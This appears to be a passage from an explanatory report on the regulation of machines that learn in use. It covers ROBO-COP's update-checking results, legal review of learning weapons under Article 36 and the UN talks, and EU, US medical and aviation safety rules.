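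The researchers also ran ten simulated tasks, each with 100 learning trials and 50 held-out tests. ROBO-COP rejected 5 of its 12 candidate updates and averaged 73.8% on the held-out tests, compared with 64.8% for the frozen policy. A third system, which trained every 30 trials and used every update without checking it, averaged 65.8%. Checking therefore seems to matter a good deal, although ROBO-COP also differed from the third system in choosing when to train.

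The average hides large differences among the six simulated tasks on which ROBO-COP adopted an update.

| Simulated task | Held-out success, frozen policy | Held-out success, ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | 6% | 60% |
| Clear cups | 34% | 66% |
| Sort recycling | 30% | 50% |
| Return a misplaced object | 92% | 86% |
| Find the biggest fruit | 90% | 76% |
| Take bananas out of a bin | 90% | 72% |

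On half of these tasks, the robot with the approved update did worse than the robot with the frozen policy. The two robots had also written different notes, so the updates may not have caused the worse results. Still, passing ROBO-COP's check didn't guarantee a better robot.

The largest gain, on block sorting, is also misleading because the frozen system's performance collapsed. It sorted the blocks successfully in 61% of its learning trials but in only 6% of the held-out tests. Without this task, ROBO-COP's average advantage over the frozen policy falls from 9.0 points to 4.0. The frozen system's policy had not changed, so the notes it wrote are the most likely cause of the drop. A robot with frozen parameters can evidently still get much worse if nobody checks its notes.

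Notes can also complicate going back to an earlier policy. While ROBO-COP tries out a bad candidate, its orchestrator may write that the learned policy can't grasp a cup. If the robot still followed that note after going back to the old policy, it would avoid using a policy that could grasp the cup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore mark such notes as unverified after each decision, so that the robot can try again.

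### How much can twenty tests show?

The physical results are more uncertain than they appear from the percentages. The table gives an exact 95% confidence interval for each result, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with it.

| Held-out result | Successes in 20 tests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pot with a lid, frozen policy | 7 | 15–59% |
| Pot with a lid, adopted update | 14 | 46–88% |
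| Mustard and carrots, frozen policy | 8 | 19–64% |
| Mustard and carrots, forced update | 4 | 6–44% |

If the adopted update had made no difference, a gap at least as large as 7 against 14 would arise by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). This is fairly good evidence that the update helped, but the improvement could be much smaller than a doubling. For the forced update, a gap at least as large as 4 against 8 would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the forced result confirms the decision not to train, but it is only weak evidence that the decision was right.

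More tests of the same versions would narrow these ranges but would not show how reliably the procedure produces good updates, because the researchers ran the learning process only once per task. Another 50 trials with the pot might have led to a worse candidate, or to none.

The robot had even less evidence when it made its decisions. It tried each candidate for up to 25 trials in simulation, but only up to 10 on the physical arm. Suppose the old policy succeeds 35% of the time, so a candidate needs a success rate of at least 25% to satisfy the rule on overall success. In 10 trials, that means at least three successes. A bad candidate with a true success rate of 20% would reach three about 32% of the time, and a candidate exactly as good as the old policy would fall short about 26% of the time. With 25 trials, these error rates would fall only to 22% and 17%.

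ROBO-COP's other checks should catch some of the bad candidates that pass this one. However, the rule on earlier skills applies only to skills with at least five calls, so a rarely used skill can get worse without blocking an update. The final reviewer is a language model, which could make mistakes that are hard to express as an error rate.

None of the checks measures force or near misses. A candidate that finishes in time by moving faster and hitting the table harder could pass them all. The checks also take place on the job, so a candidate moves a real arm before anyone has approved it. This may be acceptable when the robot handles fruit and plastic cups, but a robot near people would need a tested monitor before it tried its first candidate.

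### Safe limits without an explanation

Limits, monitors and tests can make a learning robot safer without making it easier to understand. Suppose that Robot C's force can't exceed 12 newtons and that every version passes a test. If the arm begins to tilt connectors, its engineers will know that it used no more than 12 newtons, but not why it tilted them. That might satisfy a buyer who only wants to avoid crushed fingers, but an investigator who has to decide whether other arms could develop the same habit would still have to explain the network.

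Weekly retraining would at least reduce the amount of work. Robot C could work from Monday to Friday with a frozen policy, train on Friday evening, and run the new version through the full 2,995-insertion test over the weekend, with a monitor to stop the arm if it pushed too hard. A version that failed would not be used on Monday. The maker would have four or five versions a month to keep and compare, instead of the 176 that hourly retraining produced.

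Under the Zurich schema, Robot C could then plausibly receive a medium grade for learning. ROBO-COP would find that grade harder to get because it tests its updates during the work. Robot C would learn more slowly in exchange for the better grade. If a batch of unusually stiff connectors arrived on Monday morning, the arm would have to struggle with them, or set them aside for a technician, until the following week.

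## Can a weapon that learns after fielding pass a legal review?

Robot C is retrained weekly, and its maker decides each Monday whether the new version is good enough to use. A state that arms a robot must also decide whether international law allows its use. A weapon that learns after fielding can pass this legal review if the reviewers can foresee what it might learn before the next review. They can realistically do that for a gun that adjusts its aim within fixed limits, but hardly for a weapon that retrains a large network on its own experience.

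### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state may not field a weapon whose use would be unlawful in all circumstances, but reviewers can approve one with conditions if its use would be unlawful only in some. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an armed driverless vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Its reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits its use to conditions in which it is accurate.

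More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to review their weapons. Two of those, the United States and Israel, are not parties, so at most about one party in ten is known to comply. The count may be out of date, since Buchan takes it from a 2019 article. That year, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave a similar figure on its blog for the more than 100 states that had developed or acquired weapons the year before. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so more may comply than is known, and outsiders can seldom judge how thorough a review was.

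The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would also bind states outside the treaty. Buchan thinks every state must still conduct some review before fielding a weapon, because all states have a duty to ensure respect for the laws of war. This duty to review is narrower than the one in Article 36, which also applies while a weapon is still under study and covers every rule of international law that binds the state.

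According to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute post by two US Army officers, American reviewers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. These questions suit a rifle or a shell, whose user chooses the target. If the weapon selects targets itself, reviewers also need to know whether it can do so lawfully. William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, argued in 2018 that reviewers must check whether the technology allows its users to obey the rules on targeting.

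The law has not settled how certain an attacker must be about a target, even for human soldiers. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used "reasonable belief", while at least two states have told their forces to have "reasonable certainty". A state reviewing a weapon has to choose a standard for the machine, perhaps the performance of a trained human operator. A machine that learns must also keep meeting that standard after the review.

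### How far ahead must reviewers look?

According to the ICRC's blog post, a review of a weapon that learns from its surroundings would in effect "become invalid upon its deployment". Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, considers this concern valid but often overstated, because changing individual parameters does not fundamentally alter an algorithm's behaviour. The problem is more serious for some weapons than for others. A gun that corrects its aim by a few centimetres is still much the same weapon its reviewers approved. But the quadruped in the DayDreamer experiment learned within ten minutes a new response to being pushed.

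Legal scholars start from a plain reading of Article 36, which imposes the same duty of review for every kind of weapon and requires states to fulfil it before use. They conclude that a review of a learning weapon could stay valid only if reviewers examined the learning algorithm, anticipated every event that might change the weapon's behaviour, worked out the resulting changes, and satisfied themselves that all of them would be lawful.

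A battlefield produces too many combinations of events to test, and a capable opponent will add some that nobody expected. The scholars conclude that a single advance review may be impossible for all but the most tightly constrained learning weapons.

Reviewing a weapon again at intervals after fielding defeats the preventive purpose of Article 36 if the reviews cover only what the weapon has already learned. For example, if a drone learns on Tuesday to treat people carrying shovels as fighters and reviewers examine it on Friday, soldiers will have used it for three days in a state that nobody approved. Learned changes may still require a new review, because states that conduct reviews generally count a modified weapon as new if the modification could matter legally. The scholars see no reason to treat a change differently when the weapon made it.

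The scholars therefore accept repeated reviews only if each one, including the review before fielding, covers the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. The reviewers must also be sufficiently certain that the weapon will not change beyond that. If every review meets these conditions, the weapon never operates outside what someone has assessed.

For example, a gun could learn to hit moving vehicles. If a vehicle 800 metres away crosses the gun's field of fire at 10 m/s, and the bullet averages 800 m/s, the bullet takes one second to arrive. A gun that aims straight at the vehicle therefore misses by 10 metres, but it can learn to aim 10 metres ahead by observing where its shots land.

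Suppose the software lets the aim point for a given range and speed shift by no more than 2 metres a week. If reviewers return every four weeks, they have to consider aim points up to 8 metres from the present one. With six months between reviews, that distance grows to 52 metres, which could take in the buildings along the road. The engineers could instead restrict the aim point to between 0 and 15 metres ahead of the vehicle, so that one review could cover every aim point the gun might learn for that range and speed.

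At the other extreme, a weapon that retrained its whole network every hour, as Robot C does, could change in so many ways that even an hourly review might not meet the condition. Repeated reviews are therefore most useful between these extremes, when people can predict what a weapon will learn over a month but not over ten years.

A state could also adopt Robot C's weekly arrangement and hold back each new version until reviewers had approved it. This would make the condition easy to meet, because the weapon's behaviour would not change between reviews.

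The workload also depends on how many weapons learn separately. If 200 drones each did so and every one was reviewed monthly, reviewers would have to complete 2,400 reviews a year, compared with 12 if all the drones ran the same centrally retrained version. They would also need specialists who understand the software and access to drones that may be in combat. Researchers are working on automatic tests to detect when a weapon has changed enough to need another review, but these would solve only part of the problem.

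### Better aim or new behaviour?

The same scholars distinguish between optimising and modifying a weapon's behaviour to decide when learning requires an additional review. A weapon optimises if it learns to pursue a fixed goal more efficiently. The gun optimises when it learns to aim ahead of vehicles, because its task is still to locate and shoot them.

However, the fixed goal alone doesn't make the learning harmless. Suppose the gun also learns that parked vehicles are easier to hit than moving ones. It now waits to fire until a vehicle stops, and vehicles often stop at junctions and markets. Its goal is the same and its hit rate improves, but its shots land where more civilians are likely to be.

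The scholars deal with this by counting learning as optimisation only if it does not increase the risk of behaviour that the law prohibits. In their example, a weapon may not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than its original review considered, even if doing so would destroy more targets. Learning that changes the type of risk to civilians, or increases that risk, needs a new review because the state may no longer be taking all feasible precautions.

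Learning to aim ahead would probably pass this test, since it leaves fewer stray bullets, but reviewers should still check where the remaining misses land. If the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared just as the gun fires, the vehicle covers 7 metres instead of 10 before the bullet arrives, and the bullet passes 3 metres ahead of the point on the vehicle it was aimed at. Misses used to land on road the vehicle had already left. Because some now land on road it has yet to reach, where people may be crossing, the risk affects different people, even though it is probably lower in total.

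Learning to wait for vehicles to stop would fail the test, but somebody would have to notice the change. A rule about distance would help only if the gun's sensors could recognise civilians, and it would miss other kinds of risk. For example, the gun might keep the required distance but learn to fire at dusk, when drivers are slower to react and its camera is worse at distinguishing an army truck from a civilian one. The legal test is clear enough, but nobody can tell whether a change passes it without measuring the risk before and after. Engineers can make that measurement in advance if the gun learns only one quantity, such as the aim point. If a network learns when to shoot, they would first have to think of every relevant risk, which is the same difficulty that made a single review infeasible.

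Boothby's judgment depends on what the weapon learns. He sees no legal or ethical objection to a weapon that becomes more reliable at detecting civilians and other protected people. He considers a weapon unacceptable if it can loosen constraints that are based on targeting law. For cases in between, he wants tests to establish how the learning is limited and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law.

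A single update can make a weapon better at recognising some civilians and worse at recognising others. Suppose a drone observes 900 townspeople and 100 farm workers carrying long tools, and mistakes 2% of each group for fighters, or 20 people in total. After learning in a town, it mistakes only 4 of the townspeople but 8 of the farm workers. It now recognises civilians more reliably overall, with 12 errors instead of 20, but the risk to farm workers has quadrupled. A reviewer who saw only the total would put this update on the acceptable side of Boothby's line. Boothby's tests could reveal the increased risk if they included enough farm workers, but testing all possible learning outcomes is feasible only for narrow learning.

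### When does a changed weapon need another review?

Buchan opposes reviewing AI weapons continuously while they are in service, though some states and scholars favour it. Australia, for instance, plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to their whole life, including their time in service. In Buchan's view, an existing weapon becomes new under Article 36 only after a material change. For example, software that defends a state's own computer networks would need another review if someone modified it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not.

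In both of his examples, people knowingly make the change. A weapon that learns may change materially without anyone noticing, or through many small steps, none of them material on its own. Buchan acknowledges that such weapons may develop unlawful behaviour even after comprehensive testing. If technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers, he would have the reviewers impose strict conditions, such as direct human control at all times, or refuse approval if no condition is adequate.

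His standard could work for learning weapons if engineers continuously tested the current version against the one that reviewers approved. Lawyers would review the weapon again only when a test showed a material difference.

US Directive 3000.09 sets out in more detail which changes require a new review. Under the directive, senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons, in addition to the ordinary legal review. According to the 2023 text that Kwik quotes, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside what the officials approved.

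The list includes changes outside the weapon. Even a variant with frozen software could need new approval if the army wanted to use it in a city instead of a desert, or expected the enemy to use different decoys. The directive is less clear about learning. Officials would have to decide whether a weapon that retrained itself had become a "variant", and whether new parameters in an otherwise unchanged network counted as a change to its algorithms. Kwik also quotes Sayler's stricter 2020 description of US policy, under which any change to a system's operating state would require testing and evaluation again. Read literally, that would mean retesting a gun whenever it adjusted its aim. The 2023 clause avoids this by requiring a substantial difference, but someone still has to decide which differences are substantial.

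### When the weapon stays the same

Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, points out that most rules on repeat reviews apply only when the weapon or its surroundings change. In one of his hypothetical cases, neither changes, but people discover an existing flaw. Armed drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because their software misreads a pattern on traditional local clothing. The army had tested the drones on clothing from the region, but the error occurs only when they view the pattern from a particular angle. Freezing the software would not have removed the flaw, because it was there from the beginning.

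Kwik proposes "iterative review", in which every approval is provisional. The state keeps collecting evidence from use without waiting for complaints, and reviewers can revise or withdraw an approval immediately. In the drone case, they might ban the drones from areas where people commonly wear such patterns. Kwik recommends this practice to states that have the resources for it, but he does not claim that existing law requires it. He finds it hard to read a duty to keep reviewing weapons after adoption into the wording of Article 36.

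A revised approval would probably take longer than the month in which the drones killed people. Kwik therefore also wants units in the field to monitor harm to civilians and share what they find. A platoon commander who sees one mistaken attack may think it was a freak accident. If six platoons report mistaken attacks on people in similar clothes, a superior officer can ground the drones without knowing which pattern or angle caused the mistakes. Armies already assess attacks afterwards, but Kwik cites research suggesting that these assessments often focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim and neglect civilian harm.

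Sharing reports works best when all the drones run the same software, just as pooling faults works best when the robot arms are identical. The proposal is therefore easier to apply to frozen weapons than to weapons that learn in the field, although the weapons that learn need the monitoring more.

Kwik's drone case also shows a problem with judging each function of a weapon separately. Suppose a drone's target recognition is frozen, but the drone learns to fly lower in strong wind. Flying lower changes the angle from which the camera films people, which could expose the kind of flaw Kwik describes, even though a reviewer might treat the change as legally unimportant, like Buchan's lighter drone. Reviewers who allow a drone to keep learning how to fly should also limit it to the heights and camera angles at which engineers have tested its recognition.

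### Tyres on tanks

At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and technical experts discussed an enemy who puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them as military targets. Engineers then have to update the software. According to the Lieber Institute's post on the discussion, they may have to do this within hours, while the enemy keeps changing its methods of deception. Two officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, ask when such an update requires a new legal review.

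Under US Army rules, a weapon's original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers change the weapon after fielding in a way that substantially alters its intended use or anticipated effects. A single national office in the Army's legal service must then conduct a new review. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot keep pace with innovation at the front.

The tyre update could change the weapon's effects a good deal, even though it appears minor because the weapon is still supposed to attack tanks. Suppose the weapons encounter 20 tanks with tyres on them and 1,000 civilian vehicles in one day.

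| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised tanks recognised | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks | 1 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |

The update finds eight times as many disguised tanks but endangers ten times as many civilian vehicles, perhaps because the software now associates tyres with tanks and mistakes lorries carrying tyres for tanks. A lawyer who knew only that engineers had added pictures of disguised tanks could not tell whether the anticipated effects had changed. The lawyer would need the second row of the table, which the engineers can produce only by testing.

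Those tests need not take long. The software could be given the same test as Robot C, 2,995 independent trials without an error, using recorded images of civilian vehicles. But engineers would need to have collected the images beforehand, including plenty of lorries, tractors and buses from the area. An army that started collecting them only after the first tyres appeared would probably not finish within hours.

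McKee and Colclough suggest three ways to speed up legal review. Lawyers serving with individual units could write preliminary reviews, leaving final approval to their superiors. Headquarters could review a basic system once and let commanders and legal staff in the theatre of war review later modifications. Or the national office could set up a board to fast-track urgent cases, using AI software to help sort them.

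The second proposal fits the tyre case best, provided that the original review specifies the tests an update must pass. The national office could require, for example, that no update mistake more civilian vehicles for tanks than the approved version does. A lawyer in the field would then check the test results against that requirement and refer the update to headquarters if it failed or the tests did not cover the new situation. This would also partly address Buchan's concern that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI weapons. The proposal would work much less well for a weapon that updated itself during an attack, because no lawyer could see the results before the new version was in use.

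### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group agreed on a non-binding text on 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as a possible step towards formal treaty negotiations.

The final changes removed much of the language most relevant to learning. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group deleted references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The group also deleted references to design and development, when engineers would normally decide what a weapon may learn. The text still affirms that complying with international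 law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

Human Rights Watch mentions no rule on learning or adaptation after fielding. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), began its description of these weapons with their ability to "identify, select, and engage a target", which both frozen and learning weapons may have. If the final text has no rule on learning, a weapon that learns falls under the same general restrictions as any other autonomous weapon, and each state would have to judge whether the learning made compliance impossible. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript.

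The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes that any one state can block the result.

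After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban could cover many weapons that learn in the field, but negotiators would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be. In a 2019 blog post, the ICRC had called this a crucial question that the laws of war do not clearly answer. A treaty could adopt the scholars' condition and require each state to show, before every period of use, what its weapon might learn during that period. The gun with a fixed range of aim points could meet that requirement, but a weapon that retrained its whole network in combat probably could not, even if its users had never seen it make a mistake.

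## What do civil safety rules require of machines that learn in use?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the maker of a learning machine to assess, before the machine goes on sale, the hazards that its learning could foreseeably create. Legal scholars want a similar condition for weapons. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most industrial and service robots.

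The regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. It therefore does not cover purpose-built army or police robots, although the Zurich schema is meant for buyers of such robots. It covers a fire brigade's search robot, and also Robot C in an army repair shop if the arm is an ordinary industrial model.

### Who has to assess a learning machine?

For most machinery, the maker assesses the machine and signs a declaration that it meets the requirements. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six riskier categories that a third party must assess. Two of them concern learning. One is safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The other is machines with such systems built in, for which the third party assesses only the learning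 system.

The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work. It can examine a specimen of the design, approve the maker's quality system, or verify each unit. Examining a specimen suits frozen robots better than learning ones, because twenty arms that learn separately will match the specimen on delivery but may soon differ from it and from one another.

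Whether a robot must be assessed by a notified body depends on whether its learning part performs a safety function. The regulation defines this as a function that serves a measure to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Robot C's network decides how to push a connector into a socket. If a separate, fixed circuit limits the force, the network performs no safety function, and the maker can probably assess the arm without a notified body. If the arm instead learned to recognise hands and stop for them, it would need a notified body.

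Robot A uses its friction estimate to decide when to brake. If braking protects people, the estimate is part of a safety function. A notified body must then assess the vehicle if its one-line update rule counts as machine learning. The robot with the simplest learning could therefore face the stricter procedure. This reverses the order of the Zurich grades, but it makes sense for safety, because a robot with a wrong friction estimate can brake too late and run someone over.

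### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a company blog, argues that the term covers most machine-learning components, including those that no longer learn. On this reading, the component evolved during training, and the unpredictable results appear in operation. A maker would then gain nothing under this rule by freezing a safety component.

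Wording elsewhere in the regulation fits a narrower reading better. The risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market "as an intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour will change after that point. The broad reading makes engineering sense, since a frozen network can be as opaque as a learning one, but a blog post is weak authority for a legal interpretation. A maker with a frozen safety component would do better to ask a notified body.

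The dispute may not matter yet for devices that detect people. These are on a second list, and their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Makers who follow a harmonised standard, a type of European standard, are presumed to comply with the law. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, reports that no harmonised standards for AI are available under the Regulation. A frozen network that detects people would therefore probably need a notified body under either reading.

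The lack of these standards affects robots generally. Robot C's maker can use ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, for matters such as guards and emergency stops, but following it would not create a legal presumption that the arm's learning is safe. Until the missing standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers who want to avoid liability to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology.

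### Bounds set in advance

The regulation's technical requirements rely mainly on limits. The maker must establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's "learning phase". A control system with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

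Robot A, as first described, would have trouble meeting these requirements. The friction value it learned on dry tarmac made it brake too late on wet clay, and such a change to a setting is hazardous if people might be in its path. The cap of 0.3 would solve the problem on clay but not on ice. The maker's instructions could prohibit driving on ice, but the regulation also requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and someone will take the vehicle out on a frosty morning. A lower cap, or a sensor that detects ice and slows the vehicle, would be better than a warning.

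Robot C easily meets the rule about task and movement space, but the rule doesn't help much, because the arm was still doing its task at its own bench when it learned to tilt connectors. Preventing the injury would fall under the maker's more general duty to assess foreseeable hazards. The maker may not foresee the tilt, but it can foresee that an arm learning to push connectors will sometimes break one. Under the regulation, the maker should first eliminate the hazard or minimise it by design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. A clear shield between the arm and the technician would stop splinters whatever the arm learned.

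The limit on tasks would be harder to meet for a robot that extends its own skills. Singh and colleagues' robots write new capsules from successful movements, and each capsule can become the starting point for another. Their maker would have to describe the task precisely enough for somebody to notice when a robot went beyond it. "Lifting objects of up to 10 kilograms from this table" would be precise enough, but "handling objects" would permit almost anything.

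These duties are binding, but if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet every objective, the regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible. Makers and inspectors could disagree a good deal about how close is possible for a network with ten million changing parameters.

### Explanations and records

The regulation requires explanations mainly to help operators. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why". This requirement is much narrower than the Zurich schema's question of how hard it is to explain what a robot has learned. Robot C could display "tilting left because the socket looks dark" before it moved, even if nobody knew which trials had taught it to tilt. The stated reason could also be wrong, particularly if a surrogate model produced the message.

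The rules on records are more specific.

| What the control system must allow people to record | For how long |
|---|---|
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, if the machine is self-evolving | One year after collection |
| Interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |

The machine must also be able to identify, at any time, the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A version number and a hash would largely meet both requirements.

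These records would not be enough to investigate Robot C's accident. If the fixed force limit is the arm's only safety system, the one-year rule covers the limit's decisions but not those of the network that tilted the connector. Even if the network were a safety system, a year could be too short, because data from January 2028 could be gone by March 2029, when a habit learned from them injures someone. It is also unclear whether a network that retrains itself on board counts as "uploaded" software. The regulation requires these records only so that makers can show an authority that their machines conform, so a maker who wants to explain accidents will have to plan for that separately.

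### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI in general, except systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Because adaptiveness is optional, the definition includes both frozen and learning systems.

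Article 15(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. Suppose a warehouse robot labels its own camera images and retrains on them. If it mistakes a crouching worker for a box, it stores the image under "box", and the next version is more confident that crouching people are boxes. The maker could break the loop by having people check a sample of the labels.

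Makers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. According to a recital reproduced by AI Act Explorer, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn, and makers should also have a way to report serious incidents to the authorities.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and changed how they apply to machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

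| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by a law. The added rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on feedback loops, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. For about eighteen months from January 2027, learning machines may have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules without these additions.

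The additions will cover only high-risk AI, meaning AI that is either a product requiring third-party assessment or a safety component of one. According to the Omnibus, software meant solely for purposes such as optimising performance or automation does not fulfil a safety function. Robot C's insertion network seems to fit that description. But the new definition of a safety component still includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, so a maker can't show that the network falls outside it just by calling the network an optimiser.

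### Approving changes before they happen

Several laws avoid a new assessment after every change by treating planned changes differently from unplanned ones.

Under the AI Act, a change to a system already in use is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, and if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Article 43(4) is not among the articles the Commission has to carry over into the Machinery Regulation, which has its own definition of substantial modification.

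The machinery definition of a substantial modification is harder to meet. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either a new guard or protective device whose addition means altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Suppose a factory switches on training that Robot C's maker had disabled, and the arm begins to push harder. If the existing shield is still enough, the change is not a substantial modification, even though the risk has increased. If the factory has to install a light curtain and alter the arm's safety controls to make it work, the change is substantial. The factory then takes on a manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machine assessed.

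US law has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application for each.

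Under the guidance, makers should specify whether changes will happen automatically or with human review, and whether every device will receive the same change. Suppose Robot C's arm held surgical instruments. If its maker released one tested network a week to all customers, the plan would describe uniform changes with human review. If each arm instead retrained itself every hour, the plan would need an automatic test good enough to protect each hospital's patients from errors in that hospital's version. An authorised plan therefore doesn't show that a surgical robot learns in use, so a hospital should ask which kind of change the plan allows.

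### Frozen versions in aviation

Aviation regulators come closest to requiring a frozen version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. The roadmap's guiding principles include distinguishing "learned" from "learning" AI (FAA 2024 slides). Learned AI is static in operation, while learning AI keeps adapting, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Robot B runs learned AI, and Robot C runs learning AI until its engineers freeze it.

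The FAA is concerned that learning AI systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile". It also has a principle against personifying AI, and its roadmap accordingly makes the designer and the developer responsible for meeting the requirements, "not the AI itself", so an aircraft maker could not excuse a failure on the grounds that the software had learned the fault in use.

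*Static vs. Dynamic*, a newsletter post by flyingforaliving, paraphrases an FAA roadmap in which the agency treats assurance for learning AI as a research problem and expects it to stay in a discovery phase for more than three years. The roadmap is a plan of work, not a certification rule, but it suggests that a maker who wants approval soon should submit a frozen system. NASA has flown a learning network on an F-15, but those were restricted research flights, not a test of how to certify an airliner.

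The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar distinction in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It covered offline learning, in which the model is frozen at approval, and left online learning for later work. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The rule on feedback loops could therefore apply to aircraft through those aviation rules, although it doesn't bind aircraft makers directly.

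### Robots A, B and C under the rules

No authority has ruled on these invented robots, so the table gives the most plausible reading of each set of rules. "Allowed as is" means the maker can rely on its own assessment. The medical and aviation columns cover a hypothetical device or aircraft system that learns the same way as the robot.

| Robot | EU machinery | US medical devices | US aviation |
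|---|---|---|---|
| A: friction estimate with a safe cap | Allowed after assessment, if the estimate is machine learning in a safety function; otherwise allowed as is | Allowed after assessment, as part of the original design | Outside present approval routes, if the FAA regards the estimate as learning AI |
| B: frozen walking network | Allowed as is, unless the network performs a safety function | Allowed after assessment | Allowed after assessment |
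| C: retrains every hour, behind a shield and a fixed force limit | Allowed as is, if those measures control the foreseeable hazards | Allowed after assessment, if the plan covers automatic changes that differ between devices | Outside present approval routes |
| C: frozen during the week, tested at weekends | Allowed as is, on the same condition | Allowed after assessment, if the plan covers the weekly versions | Allowed after assessment of each version |

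Civil safety rules treat the hourly version of Robot C differently in factories, aircraft and surgery. A factory can put a shield around an arm, so machinery rules can allow a good deal of uncertainty about what the arm will learn. Aviation and medical rules can allow less, because a shield can't protect passengers from an aircraft's control software, and a surgical arm has to touch the patient.

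### Objections from makers and safety bodies

Before the Omnibus, a single component could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. EUROGIP's examples include an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. According to the Omnibus, late standards and late national preparations also made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The Omnibus moves the requirements for machinery into one law, which should in principle spare makers a second assessment.

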